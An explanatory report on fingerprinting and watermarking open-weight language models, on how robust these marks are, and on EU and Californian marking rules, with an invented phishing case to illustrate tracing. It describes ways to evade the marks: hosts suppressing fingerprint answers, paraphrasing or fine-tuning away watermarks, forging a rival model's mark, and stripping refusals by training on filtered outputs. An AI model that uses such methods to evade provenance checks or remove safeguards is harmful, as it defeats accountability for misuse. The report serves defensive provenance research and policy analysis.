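The firmly memorised answer survives an ordinary customer's fine-tuning but stands out to a watchful host. The same fine-tuning has nearly erased the other answer, which would have been much harder to spot. Nasery, Hayase and colleagues saw this pattern in their experiments, where the fingerprints that fine-tuning erased tended to be the ones whose answers the marked model had given a lower probability.

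The choice of answers partly determines how bad the trade-off is. The same researchers put 1,024 fingerprints into a Llama model, with and without measures to keep it close to the original, then fine-tuned it on a standard set of instructions.

| Type of answer | Kept close to original? | Benchmark score after marking | Fingerprints surviving fine-tuning |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Random | No | 43.5 | 39.8% |
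| Random | Yes | 55.8 | 8.9% |
| Sensible but uncommon | No | 58.0 | 97.1% |
| Sensible but uncommon | Yes | 61.1 | 77% |

For both types of answer, adding the fingerprints more gently preserved more of the model's ability but fewer of the fingerprints. Sensible answers preserved more of both, probably because the model had less to unlearn. Even so, a hostile host suppressed every Perinucleus fingerprint. FPEdit and EditMF edit the weights directly instead of fine-tuning. Nasery and colleagues found that FPEdit left the model less overconfident, which made its fingerprints harder to suppress, though most still failed.

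The researchers recommend that future methods use natural questions, avoid answers that stand out in the model's probabilities, stop relying on exact wording and make each fingerprint independent of the others. They consider domain-specific watermarks promising because these don't depend on a memorised reply.

### A newer method that spells out a name

Hong, Peng and colleagues follow some of this advice in *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026). Their method, SimPrint, uses 192 ordinary questions that each have two reasonable answers. The owner secretly decides which answer counts as 0 and which as 1. Together, the model's answers encode an eight-letter word using an error-correcting code. The model already gives the answer the code needs for about half the questions, and a small edit to the weights changes its answers to the rest.

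The code arranges the replies in 24 groups of eight. The owner can recover the word as long as:

2 × (groups with a wrong reply) + (groups with a missing reply) ≤ 16

The owner also registers the word and the secret key with a timestamping service before release. Otherwise, someone could question any model and then assign the 0s and 1s so that its replies spelled out their own name.

SimPrint recovered the word in every reported test on three models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The tests covered fine-tuning, merging, pruning, quantization, changed standing instructions and reworded questions. Instructional Fingerprinting did far worse in the same comparison. On one Qwen model, fine-tuning on any of three common datasets erased all its fingerprint answers.

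But these are mostly changes that an honest user might make. The main tests don't include a host that knows about SimPrint and adjusts its replies to defeat it, which is how the earlier methods were broken. SimPrint's questions look natural and it doesn't need exact wording, so it should avoid two of the four weaknesses. It may have a different one, because a single wrong reply spoils a whole group of eight. Nine wrong replies in nine different groups would exceed the code's limit. If 5% of all replies were wrong at random, the owner would fail to recover the word a little under half the time.

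A host would still have to cause those errors without annoying customers who ask similar questions, which might be difficult. The perfect scores show that SimPrint withstands ordinary modification, but its resistance to a determined host will remain unknown until someone tries this.

### Models that nobody can question

All of these methods need replies from the suspect model, so they suit a dispute with a company that sells access to one. They are much less useful against the hostile uses described earlier. Outsiders could read CopyCop's articles but could not send questions to the model that wrote them, or to the local models in the Malian surveillance platform and on the Chinese researcher's internal network. If police seized a computer running one of these models, they could compare the weights and would not need secret questions.

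Investigators may still be able to question a privately run model if it talks to strangers. For example, they could pose as victims and put secret questions to a chatbot that a criminal group uses for scams. The group would probably have told the chatbot to stick to its script, but that may not hide a fingerprint. Russinovich and colleagues told a marked Llama model to discuss only the weather, and calculated that five attempts with natural questions would get two secret answers with 99% probability. The group could also use the methods that Nasery and colleagues tested against the fingerprint, though it may not care whether anyone finds out that its chatbot runs on Llama. A match would not show who was running the scam.

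## Watermarks trained into the weights of text models

Secret questions don't help when investigators have only a model's output, as with CopyCop's articles. A watermark suits these cases better because the evidence is in the text itself.

### Green and red lists

The most prominent kind of text watermark comes from *A Watermark for Large Language Models* by Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023). Each time the model is about to produce a token, the program running it does three things:

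1. It combines the previous token with a secret key to get a random-looking number.
2. It uses that number to divide the whole vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The share of green tokens is called γ.
3. It adds a fixed bonus, δ, to the model's score for every green token, then picks a token as usual.

Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green, and the next token has a 25% chance of being green. A bonus of 2 multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4, which raises that chance to 71%. But if one red token had a 99% chance, the same bonus would raise the chance of a green token only from 1% to about 7%. The word after "Barack" will therefore nearly always be "Obama", whichever list it is on. The lists change with every token, so a reader is unlikely to notice a pattern.

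Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists from the text alone, without running the model, and count the green tokens. If G of the T tokens are green, the test score is:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

The numerator is how many more green tokens the text has than unmarked text would have on average. The denominator is the standard deviation expected by chance. For 200 tokens and γ = 0.25, unmarked text should have about 50 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 6.1.

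- With 90 green tokens, z = (90 − 50) / 6.12, or about 6.5. Fewer than one in a billion unmarked texts would score this high.
- If someone modifies the text until only 60 green tokens remain, z = (60 − 50) / 6.12, or about 1.6. Around 6% of unmarked texts would score at least this high, so the mark is effectively gone.

Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest requiring a score above 4, which would wrongly flag about 3 unmarked texts in 100,000. In this example, that means at least 75 green tokens. In one of their experiments, where half the vocabulary was green, the test caught 98.4% of marked 200-token passages. Most of the passages it missed allowed few choices of wording, such as text the model had memorised.

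Repeated phrases can cause false alarms. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a journalist who writes the full name 50 times gets 50 green tokens from a single coincidence. The simplest remedy is to count each pair of neighbouring tokens only once.

### Moving the pattern into the weights

The program carries out these steps, so anyone running an open-weight model can leave them out. Many users would do so by accident, because the free program they chose may not include a watermark. In *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2023) trained a model to favour green tokens without the program adding a watermark.

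They used distillation, with a watermarked teacher and an unmarked student that started as the same model. The teacher reads a passage and calculates the probabilities for the next token, including the green bonus. Training then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the total of:

difference(teacher's probabilities with the bonus, student's own probabilities)

The student learns which tokens tend to be green after which others. Because this preference is in its weights, the student produces watermarked text even when run with ordinary software. Gu and colleagues also tried training the student on 640,000 passages written by the teacher. This method needs only the teacher's text, so a forger could use it too.

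The transfer worked well with the 7-billion-weight version of Llama 2. For a typical 200-token passage, the probability of a pattern this strong arising by chance was about 7 in a billion. The mark was weaker than the one added by software, but still easy to detect. It remained detectable after every change the researchers made to how the program picks tokens, and it was strongest when the program always picked the most probable one.

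Subtler watermarks were harder to teach. *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023) describes versions whose lists depend on several previous tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the student must learn 50,000 divisions of the vocabulary if the lists depend on one previous token, and 2.5 billion if they depend on two. When Gu and colleagues tried lists that depend on two previous tokens, about 1 in 10 unmarked texts would have matched the pattern as well as the typical marked passage did. Training five times as long reduced this to about 1 in 80.

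More seriously, further fine-tuning on ordinary text removed even the strong marks. Gu and colleagues suggested using the method for finished chat models because people are less likely to fine-tune them. That assumption looks optimistic, given how many people alter chat models to remove their refusals.

### Testing the marks against ordinary changes

In *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025) measured how well watermarks trained into a model's weights survive the changes people normally make to a model. They watermarked Llama 2 in several ways, altered each version and had it write 100 passages of 200 tokens.

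Two of the methods use distillation. One teaches the model to use green lists, and the other, KTH, teaches it to follow a secret sequence of numbers. The other two methods edit the model directly. Unremovable adds an extra layer that slightly favours some tokens, and GaussMark adds secret random noise to existing weights. The table shows the percentage of marked passages detected when the test wrongly flags 5% of unmarked ones.

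| Change to the model | Green lists | KTH | Unremovable | GaussMark |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 99 | 81 | 98 | 99 |
| Quantization to 4 bits | 98–99 | 77–78 | 98–99 | 95–97 |
| Pruning half the weights | 98–100 | 76–89 | Not tested | 91–97 |
| Merging, 30% unmarked original | 82 | 18 | 98 | 82 |
| Merging, 50% unmarked original | 50 | 15 | 93 | 68 |
| Merging, 70% unmarked original | 17 | 11 | 83 | 33 |
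| Fine-tuning on web text, 500 steps | 35 | 9 | 24 | 48 |
| Fine-tuning on web text, 2,500 steps | 22 | 10 | 23 | 29 |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics, 2,500 steps | 55 | 12 | 51 | 66 |

Casper and colleagues list quantization among the changes that can make a watermark undetectable, but here it had very little effect on detection. Quantization and pruning methods are designed to keep the model's behaviour as close as possible to the original, and that includes the watermark. Merging with the unmarked original weakens the watermark, and fine-tuning on web text trains the model to write without it. The test flags 5% of unmarked text, so the 9% or 10% for KTH after fine-tuning is close to no detection.

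Unremovable's good results against merging are misleading. Its watermark needs an extra layer that no prominent open-weight model has, so a user could find the layer and switch it off.

The type of fine-tuning made a large difference. After 2,500 steps with LoRA, a popular lighter method that trains a small set of added weights, the green-list mark was still detectable in 99% of passages when the training text was mathematics, but in only 52% when it was web text. The researchers measured all these results on general news-style text. The mark was much weaker when they tested a mathematics-tuned model on mathematical text, so a specialist model may lose its watermark in the subject it is used for.

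Gloaguen and colleagues also trained the watermark into GPT-2, a small, old model, using about 9 billion tokens of text instead of 40 million. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, detection was 91% to 96%, compared with 66% for the standard amount of training. After fine-tuning on web text, it was 79% to 84%, compared with 73%. More training helps, but it would be expensive for a large model, and the gain was smallest against the kind of fine-tuning that did the most damage.

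### WAPITI: copying a mark to fine-tuned models

Developers often publish several fine-tuned versions of one model. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024) found in *WAPITI* that distilling a watermark into a version trained for mathematics almost destroyed its mathematical ability. They proposed marking the base model once and copying the change in its weights to the others:

marked fine-tuned model = fine-tuned model + λ × (marked base model − unmarked base model)

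If watermarking changes one weight of the base model from 0.50 to 0.53, and the same weight is 0.61 in the fine-tuned model, then λ = 1 adds the full 0.03 change to the fine-tuned weight, making it 0.64. This works because fine-tuning and watermarking seem to change the weights in largely unrelated directions.

The fine-tuned Llama models kept their skills. With green-list watermarks, a watermarked passage showed stronger signs of the watermark than a human-written one about 90% to 92% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. For Pythia, a smaller chat model, the figure was only 61%.

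WAPITI's developers call it robust to fine-tuning, but this overstates their results. After 400 steps of further training on web text, both the watermark and the model's mathematical ability had weakened substantially. The developers argue that removing the watermark also ruins the model. But training a mathematics model on general web text would probably weaken its mathematics with or without a watermark, and an attacker could include mathematical examples to prevent this. The main experiments don't cover merging or quantization.

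The difference between the marked and unmarked weights also has to stay secret, because anyone who has it can subtract it to remove the watermark. A developer who has already published the unmarked base model therefore can't safely publish a marked version.

### GaussMark: noise as the key

In *GaussMark* (Block, Rakhlin and Sekhari, 2025), the developer draws random numbers from a bell curve, adds them to the weights of one layer and keeps them as the key. The method uses no green lists or training. The noise is small enough to have little effect on quality, but it makes the model slightly more likely to produce certain texts.

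To test a text, the developer asks how its probability under the original model would change if each of those weights rose a little. This gives a list of sensitivities, one per weight. If the marked model wrote the text, the sensitivities should tend to line up with the noise:

score = (sum of each noise value × its sensitivity) / (σ × length of the list of sensitivities)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, and the length is the square root of the sum of the squared sensitivities. Suppose the noise on three weights is 0.2, −0.1 and 0.2, with σ = 0.2, and the text's sensitivities are 3, −2 and 6. The sum is 0.6 + 0.2 + 1.2 = 2, the length is 7, and the score is 2 / (0.2 × 7), or about 1.4. That is weak evidence, but a real layer has millions of weights, so a small tendency can add up.

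GaussMark's best feature is its control of false alarms. If a text has no connection with the noise, its score follows a standard bell curve exactly, regardless of who wrote it or in what style. The developer can therefore choose a false-alarm rate without guessing how people write. But the test is more cumbersome than counting green tokens because it requires the model as well as the key. The formula also uses the prompt, which an investigator with only a phishing email would not have.

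Block and colleagues report that the mark is fairly resistant to inserted, deleted and substituted words and to translation into another language and back. They acknowledge that it is somewhat less detectable and less resistant to such changes than green lists, though it harms the text less. Gloaguen and colleagues found that it withstands quantization and pruning but little merging or fine-tuning. As with WAPITI, someone who has the unmarked original can subtract its weights from those of the marked model, which in this case reveals the key itself.

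### Training against merging

The newest of these repairs, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, targets merging. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) make one change to the distillation process. At every step they average the student with the unmarked original, in random proportions, and measure how well the merged model matches the watermarked teacher. They then adjust the student so that the next merged model will match better. TAR's developers used a similar idea when they simulated fine-tuning attacks on a safeguard.

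The researchers tested a version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, using a stricter test that wrongly flags 1% of unmarked text. Before any changes to the model, the test detected the watermark in 98% of English passages, about the same as with ordinary distillation. The researchers then fine-tuned one copy on mathematics and another on German, and merged the two by averaging their weights.

| Language or subject of the text | Ordinary distillation | Trained against merging |
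|---|---:|---:|
| English | 32.6% | 46.6% |
| German | 26.0% | 72.5% |
| Mathematics | 5.0% | 42.1% |

Merging had restored part of the mark, since the test had detected only 17% of German passages from one parent and 40% from the other. The method also helped with other kinds of watermark. After an equal merge with the unmarked original, detection of KTH was about 87%, compared with 2% for ordinary distillation. Detection of GaussMark, which the researchers did not adapt, fell from 89% to 34%.

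But the new training gave almost no protection against fine-tuning by itself. Across three fine-tuned copies and three kinds of text, detection fell to between 17% and 54%, compared with 14% to 52% for ordinary distillation. Scharff and colleagues say a different method, PRO, improves resistance to fine-tuning, but they did not combine it with the new training. They also leave longer chains of merges, some more aggressive merging methods and larger models for future work, and their main experiments don't include quantization or rewritten text.

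The watermark also makes the model slightly less capable. The original solved 85.0% of a set of school mathematics problems, and the marked version solved 81.9%. A developer competing with unmarked models might not accept even that drop.

### Rewritten text, short messages and code

An attacker can leave the weights alone and change the text. In the 200-token example, unmarked text would have about 50 green tokens, so the watermark added the other 40. If rewriting replaces a share f of the pairs of neighbouring tokens, the expected number of green tokens is:

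90 − 40f

The number of green tokens drops below the required 75 once f, the share of pairs replaced, exceeds 37.5%. Changing one token alters the two pairs it forms with its neighbors, so scattered changes to about a fifth of the tokens could be enough. A thorough paraphrase that replaced three-quarters of the pairs would leave about 60 green tokens and a score of 1.6. The attacker could get such a paraphrase from any unmarked model.

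Longer texts tolerate more editing. If 30% of the tokens are still green after a paraphrase, as in that example, the score reaches 4 at 1,200 tokens. Gu and colleagues found that their watermarks survived random changes to about 20% to 30% of tokens, but paraphrasing by another model is a harder test, and an attacker could also fine-tune the watermarked model before generating text. An investigator could sometimes compensate for heavy rewriting by combining many articles from one network, but only if they came from the same model.

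Short texts are hard to detect even when they haven't been edited. At 45% green, the rate in the first example, a text needs about 75 tokens to reach a score of 4. A 30-token scam message would score only about 2.5. *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* (2024) states that, in general, detection requires a long enough passage from the marked model. Stronger marks need less text, and one 36-token example from Kirchenbauer and colleagues scored 7.4. But a larger green bonus also makes the writing worse.

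Code is harder to watermark than prose because the model has fewer choices. After the start of a standard loop, for example, the next dozen tokens are almost fixed. A strong bonus for green-list tokens could make the model choose tokens that break the program. *Who Wrote this Code?* (2023) proposes a version of the green-list method for code, but no method can hide much of a pattern where there is only one sensible next token. The system commands that LameHug requested from Qwen were short and predictable, so they would have been among the hardest outputs to mark. Comments and variable names give the model more freedom, but compiling the program into machine code usually removes them.

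### Planting a mark to blame another model

Gu and colleagues showed that a forger can copy a watermark without knowing the key. They used software to add a green-list watermark to the answers of a chat version of Llama 2, as a hosted service might. They then discarded the refusals and trained another model, Alpaca, on the remaining answers. In a standard test, the Llama model answered none of the harmful questions, while the retrained Alpaca gave harmful answers to 71% of them, usually with traces of the Llama model's watermark.

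The forgery was far from perfect. For a typical harmful answer, the chance of finding such a strong pattern in unmarked text was 0.2%. A test with a 1% false-alarm rate would count that answer as watermarked, but the stricter test that Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest would not. A forger with more samples might do better. Gu and colleagues conclude that nobody should use a watermark to blame a particular model.

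With an open-weight model, a forger can skip this work. Gloaguen and colleagues point out that anyone can download the watermarked model, get past its refusals and produce text with a genuine watermark. A state could, for example, write propaganda with a rival country's model and let investigators find the watermark. The test would correctly identify the model, but that would not be evidence of who was responsible.

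The developer also has to decide who gets the key. If social media companies and police forces all have it, some of them may leak it, and an attacker could then edit each text until the test no longer detected the watermark. If only the developer has the key, everyone else has to trust its results.

Outsiders without the key can look for a watermark by checking whether a model's word preferences depend on the preceding few tokens, as they would with green lists. But *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026), which examines such an audit of a commercial model, warns that some natural preferences can't be told apart from a watermark. Such audits are therefore weak evidence that a model is watermarked.

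### What a result can prove

A high score is good evidence that a text is connected with the key. The text may come from the marked model, a descendant of it, or another model trained on its output. It may also be partly human-written, since a person can add paragraphs to a marked draft. As with fingerprints, false matches add up when someone checks many texts. Among a million human-written posts, a threshold of 4 would wrongly flag about 30, while a test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag 50,000.

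A low score means much less, unless the investigator knows that nobody altered the model or the text. Suppose investigators think there is a 50% chance that a passage came from a marked model and that otherwise it is unmarked. Using Gloaguen and colleagues' figures for green lists, with a 5% false-alarm rate, the chance after the test would be:

| Possible source | After a positive result | After a negative result |
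|---|---:|---:|
| Unaltered marked model | 95% | 1% |
| Marked model after 500 steps of fine-tuning on web text | 88% | 41% |

If a test finds no watermark, the text almost certainly did not come from the unaltered model, but it is almost as likely as before to have come from a fine-tuned copy. Hostile users have good reason to use an altered copy, and many would want one anyway to avoid refusals. The main durability tests did not include refusal-removal tools like Heretic, so it's unclear how much of a watermark would remain after their use.

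Even a perfect watermark would not identify the user of a public model. The provider of a hosted model could give each account its own key, but everyone who downloads a public model gets the same mark. If Llama 3 had carried a watermark, the mark would have appeared in every user's text, including CopyCop's articles, and would not have pointed to John Mark Dougan.

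## European and Californian rules on marking what open models produce

Developers have little commercial reason to watermark an open-weight model, because the mark can slightly weaken the model and users can remove it. The European Union and California now require some companies to mark AI output anyway. The European rule applies to whoever offers a finished AI product, and the Californian rule applies mainly to developers of popular image, video and audio generators.

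### What Article 50(2) requires

The EU's AI Act distinguishes models from AI systems, which are products built around one or more models, such as chatbots or image editors. Article 50(2) applies to providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video. A provider is anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and then sells it, gives it away or puts it to use under their own name.

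Providers must mark the output in a machine-readable way, so that software can detect that AI generated or altered it. The mark doesn't have to be visible to readers or viewers. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Article 50* (2026) notes an exception for systems that only help with standard editing or don't substantially alter what the user supplied.

The marking must also be "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as is technically feasible, allowing for cost and the state of the art. The Act doesn't set numerical thresholds for these requirements. Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, a voluntary code written by independent experts for the European Commission, provides the detail. Companies that sign it must generally put two marks on images, audio, video and formatted documents such as PDFs: digitally signed metadata (information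 attached to the file) and an imperceptible watermark. Plain text can't carry metadata, so it needs only a watermark. Signatories must watermark any plain text longer than 200 tokens, even though detection may be unreliable at that length.

Under the Code, robust marks should survive ordinary changes such as cropping, compression, paraphrasing, and translation into another language and back. Signatories must also test how well their marks withstand deliberate removal and forgery. But the ordinary changes listed in the Code all affect the content, and the list omits fine-tuning, merging and quantization, which change the model. A watermark could therefore pass every listed test and still disappear when a customer fine-tunes the model.

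Article 50 of the AI Act took effect on 2 August 2026. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since 27 July, gave systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking their output. The duty now applies to both old and new systems. *EU rules requiring labels on AI-generated content take effect* (Hamit, 2026) reports that national authorities will do most of the enforcement and that fines can reach €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide turnover.

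### Why a file of weights is usually exempt

Article 50 does not explicitly apply to general-purpose models, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard points out. According to Reed Smith, another law firm, the final version of the Commission's *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026) keeps open-source systems under Article 50 but treats open-source models as components. A free licence therefore doesn't exempt a finished chatbot, but a developer that uploads only weights probably has no duty to mark anything. The guidelines don't bind the courts, which could take a different view.

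The duty passes instead to companies that build products on other people's models, and Paul, Weiss confirms that these companies are covered. This makes some sense, because the company running the product controls the program that generates the output and can add a watermark there. But it also means the EU doesn't require a mark in the weights, the one thing every user of an open model has.

### What happened to the clause on open weights

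Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *First Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (December 2025) went further than the later Code. It would have required signatories that release open-weight models to use "structural marking techniques encoded in the weights during model training". The draft's glossary describes the security of such a mark as "inherently limited", because the watermarking key is at least implicitly part of the download.

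The law firm Slaughter and May noted that this draft placed duties on models, although the Act places them on systems. The requirement was gone by March 2026, when Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues (2026) explained in *Second Draft Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* that they had made everything that went beyond the Act voluntary. The final text of 10 June did not restore the requirement.

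| Provision | First draft, December 2025 | Second draft, March 2026 | Final text, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marks trained into open weights | Required | Training is one optional way to add a watermark | Training is not among the examples given |
| Marking by model developers generally | Required before release | Encouraged | Encouraged |
| Open-source developers' duty to prohibit removal of marks | Must prohibit removal in their terms or documentation | Need only alert users to the requirement | Need only alert users to a "best practice", which covers metadata but not watermarks |

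The provisions that remain for open-weight models are therefore mostly encouragement. The Code encourages developers to watermark "at the model level" and to make the watermark easy to use in the program that runs the model, but it defines "encouraged" as purely voluntary. A developer may also sign the Code on behalf of a model, in which case the commitments apply to the model "as appropriate".

Dropping the requirement was probably right legally, since a code meant to help companies comply with Article 50 shouldn't add a duty that the article doesn't contain. The technical loss is also smaller than it looks, because ordinary fine-tuning erases much of a text watermark trained into the model. But a small company that builds on an open model now has to arrange its own marking, and may not realise this.

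### Which open-weight developers signed

By 18 November 2026, 103 organisations had signed the Code's section for providers, according to the European Commission (2026). They include several companies that release open weights: Meta, Mistral, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Cohere, Black Forest Labs and Aleph Alpha. The developers of the strongest Chinese open models (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai and Xiaomi) are not on the list, and neither are Amazon, Nvidia, IBM and LG.

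The list doesn't show whether a company signed for its downloadable models or only for its hosted products, so Meta's signature doesn't guarantee that its next open model will contain a watermark. Alibaba hasn't signed, but it isn't necessarily breaking the law. Providers that haven't signed must still comply with Article 50, and the European Commission explains that they will have to convince each national authority separately that their own methods are adequate.

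### California's licence terms

California's AI Transparency Act, SB 942, became law in 2024. A 2025 amendment, AB 853, postponed its start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, when Article 50 also takes effect. SB 942 covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that has more than a million monthly visitors or users and is publicly accessible in California. The marking duty applies to images, video and audio but not to text, so it would not cover articles like CopyCop's.

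A covered provider must offer a free detection tool and put a hidden disclosure in the content its system creates. As far as is feasible and reasonable, the disclosure must include the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time of creation and a unique identifier. It must also be permanent or extraordinarily difficult to remove, as far as is technically feasible.

Unlike the EU, California deals directly with what happens when a licensee breaks the marking:

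1. A covered provider that licenses its system must require the licensee, by contract, to keep the system able to add the disclosure.
2. If the provider learns that a licensee has altered the system so that it no longer can, the provider must revoke the licence within 96 hours.
3. The licensee must then stop using the system.

A provider that breaks these rules faces a penalty of $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation. If a licensee keeps using the model after losing its licence, the state's Attorney General or local government lawyers can ask a court to stop it.

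These terms work much better for a company that licenses its model to a few dozen known customers than for one that releases open weights. Many open models use Apache 2.0, a standard licence that is irrevocable under its own terms, so a covered developer would have to add conditions or choose another licence. It is also unclear how to count monthly users of an offline model, because one download might serve nobody or a thousand people. Revoking a licence would not stop users who ignore its terms, as ChatBIT's makers did.

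AB 853, as signed in October 2025, also covers websites that offer the weights or source code of generative AI systems for download. From 1 January 2027, such a site may not knowingly offer Californians a system that doesn't add the required disclosures. The word "knowingly" greatly limits this rule. Hugging Face would risk breaking it by continuing to offer an image model after someone showed that the model left no mark, but the rule doesn't clearly require it to test every upload. From the same date, large social networks and search engines may not knowingly strip standard provenance data from content, to the extent technically feasible.

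### A Chinese model, a French product and a fake photograph

Suppose a Chinese company publishes the weights of an image generator with a watermark trained into them. In January 2027 a firm in Lyon fine-tunes the model on photographs and sells the result as an online advertising tool in France and California. The fine-tuning erases the watermark, and nobody at the firm notices. A political consultant in Marseille then uses the tool to make a realistic picture of the mayor accepting a bribe, and posts it on a social network without a label.

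| Who | Under Article 50 | Under California's rules |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese developer | Probably no duty to mark | If over the million-user threshold, must mark output, set licence terms and revoke the Lyon firm's licence on learning of the change |
| Lyon firm | Liable for the missing marks | Must stop using the model if the developer revokes its licence; probably liable for missing marks only if its own tool passes the threshold |
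| Consultant | Liable for the missing label | No duty |
| Social network | No duty to label | No duty to add a mark that was never there |

The Chinese developer's position in Europe would change if it also ran a website where Europeans could generate images, because the website would be an AI system. But Reed Smith reports that a foreign provider should not be liable solely because of use in the EU that it neither authorised nor could foresee.

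The original model's watermark does not excuse the Lyon firm. Bontcheva and colleagues let companies rely on marks from a model's developer, but the companies remain responsible for their own output. The firm could easily have avoided the mistake, because it runs the tool on its own servers and could add a watermark and signed metadata to each finished image. If it is a small company with a turnover of €20 million, the maximum fine is €600,000, because the Act applies the lower of its two limits to small and medium-sized businesses.

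The consultant has a separate duty. Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must visibly disclose that it was made with AI, whether or not the file also has a hidden mark. A private individual would normally be outside the law, but the exception is narrow. According to Conventus Law's commentary on a draft of the guidelines, it would not protect a deepfake of a local mayor shared on social media to criticise policy decisions. Conventus Law adds that platforms that only transmit AI content don't have the duties of those who use AI to make it. Someone who reposted the consultant's picture would probably have no labelling duty either, because they never used the AI system.

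California puts more of the burden on the first company in the chain, which is also the hardest to reach. The state can't easily collect $5,000 a day from a Chinese developer with no American assets, and the developer might never hear about the Lyon firm. AB 853 gives the state another way to enforce the rules if the firm uploads its altered model to Hugging Face, which would have to take the model down for Californians once it knew the marks were missing.

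If the tool wrote articles instead of making pictures, the Lyon firm would still be liable in Europe, but California's marking rules would not apply. The consultant could publish an article on politics without a label if a person had properly reviewed it and somebody took editorial responsibility for it.

### Hostile users and everyone else

The law can apply to hostile users and still be hard to enforce against them. Hamit reports that the EU rules apply to companies abroad if people in the EU use their AI output, which could include CopyCop's operators. But a Kremlin-supported network is very unlikely to label its fake news because the EU requires it, and a fine would be very difficult to collect.

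LKM Company, the French agency that Anthropic banned over its fake news sites, is a better target for enforcement. If it ran those sites today, French authorities could fine it for publishing unlabelled AI text on public affairs. They would need evidence that AI had written the articles, but wouldn't have to identify the model or prove that the articles were false. LKM could claim that its staff had reviewed the text, though Hamit notes that checking only spelling, grammar and formatting doesn't count. The labelling duty may therefore matter more than the watermark when a hostile user has a registered office in Europe.

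Infostart's *Mostantól vízjelezni kell az AI által készített képeket, videókat, szövegeket* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the December deadline, warns that people can also use an open model to remove a hosted chatbot's watermark by paraphrasing the text. Article 50 requires robustness only as far as technically feasible, so the chatbot's provider wouldn't necessarily have broken the law.

The rules should work better for content that nobody has tried to disguise. Signatories to the Code must give police, journalists and researchers free access to their detectors, with no limit on requests, though access to text detectors may come with extra safeguards. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their watermark detectors work together in some way, so that an investigator doesn't have to guess which company's tool to try. If the match is with a hosted service, the timestamp and unique identifier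 that California requires could help the company find the right account, but an offline copy of an open model has no accounts to search.

The rules may also influence developers they don't bind. Companies like the Lyon firm now have a financial reason to prefer open models with marks that survive fine-tuning, or models that come with good marking software. A Chinese developer that wants European business customers might supply these even without a legal duty. That would prevent many accidental losses of marks, but a hostile user could still choose one of the many unmarked models already in circulation.

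## What tracing one attack would require of developers and states

Even if a hostile user happened to choose a model with a durable mark, investigators would still have to trace a few recovered messages to a person. The following incident, including the model, companies and hospital, is invented.

In February 2027, three people download Heron, an open-weight model with 30 billion weights, whose Chinese developer has trained a green-list watermark into it. They fine-tune it on stolen emails between hospitals and suppliers. In March, they rent a server from a cloud company, run their copy there and use it to send 40 emails to the finance office of a hospital in Ohio. The emails appear to come from the hospital's surgical glove supplier and give new bank details. The hospital pays $240,000 before the real supplier asks about the missing payment.

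### From the emails to the customer

The hospital can hand over the emails voluntarily, so investigators don't need a court order for them. Each email has about 120 tokens, which is too short for a useful watermark test. Suppose unmarked text would be 25% green and the fine-tuned copy still writes 30% green. One email then has about 36 green tokens instead of 30, for a score of only 1.3. But the investigators can pool all 40 emails. If they count repeated phrases once, perhaps 2,000 pairs of tokens remain:

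z = (600 − 500) / √(2,000 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 5.2

That is a strong match, but if fine-tuning had cut the green share to 26%, the pooled score would be 1.0 and the investigators would learn almost nothing.

They also need the developer's key, or the developer's help. An American court could probably order an American company to run the test, but Heron's developer has no offices or assets in the United States and can ignore the request.

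Suppose Heron's developer agrees to help. The investigators now know that the emails probably came from Heron or a descendant of it, but people have downloaded Heron 3 million times and nobody keeps a list of where the copies run. So the investigators still have to find the host by ordinary means, which they could have done without testing for a watermark.

The group sent the emails through a webmail account, and the webmail company recorded the network address behind each sign-in. The Stored Communications Act, the main US law on such records, lets investigators get them with a subpoena, a legal demand that usually doesn't need a judge's prior approval. Public registers show that the address belongs to the cloud company. Cloud addresses pass from one customer to the next, so investigators have to ask who was using this one at the exact time of the sign-in.

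A second subpoena gets investigators the customer's name, payment details and connection records. To read the server's disk, they generally need a warrant, which a judge has to approve. They should move quickly, because the cloud company may wipe the disk when the rental ends. US law lets them require the company to preserve the data it already has for 90 days, and they can renew that requirement once. If the company is entirely foreign, the US government has to ask another government for help, which often takes months, and the records may be gone by then.

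The disk could hold the altered weights, the stolen emails and drafts of the fraudulent ones. Comparing the weights with Heron's would identify the model much more reliably than the watermark did, but the drafts would matter far more in court. The customer's name may still belong to someone whose card the group stole, in which case investigators have to trace the bank account that received the $240,000 and the sign-ins to the cloud account until one of them leads to a person.

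### The same attack from a home computer

At 4 bits per weight, Heron takes up about 15 gigabytes, so a good gaming computer can run it. If the group runs it on one, the watermark test gives the same result as before, but there is no cloud customer to identify, no disk to search until police find the computer, and no company that can cut the group off. The webmail and bank records remain. If the group hides its network address when it signs in, the money is probably the best lead.

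Investigators could ask the site that hosts Heron for the address of everyone who downloaded it before March, but a judge should refuse a request that broad. Nearly all of those people are innocent, and the group may have copied the file from a friend. Once there is a suspect, investigators could reasonably ask whether one particular address downloaded Heron in February, although a positive answer would prove very little.

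### Searching a registry of 1,000 models

The investigators had no obvious reason to suspect Heron in particular, so they would need a registry of watermarks to test the emails against every registered model at once.

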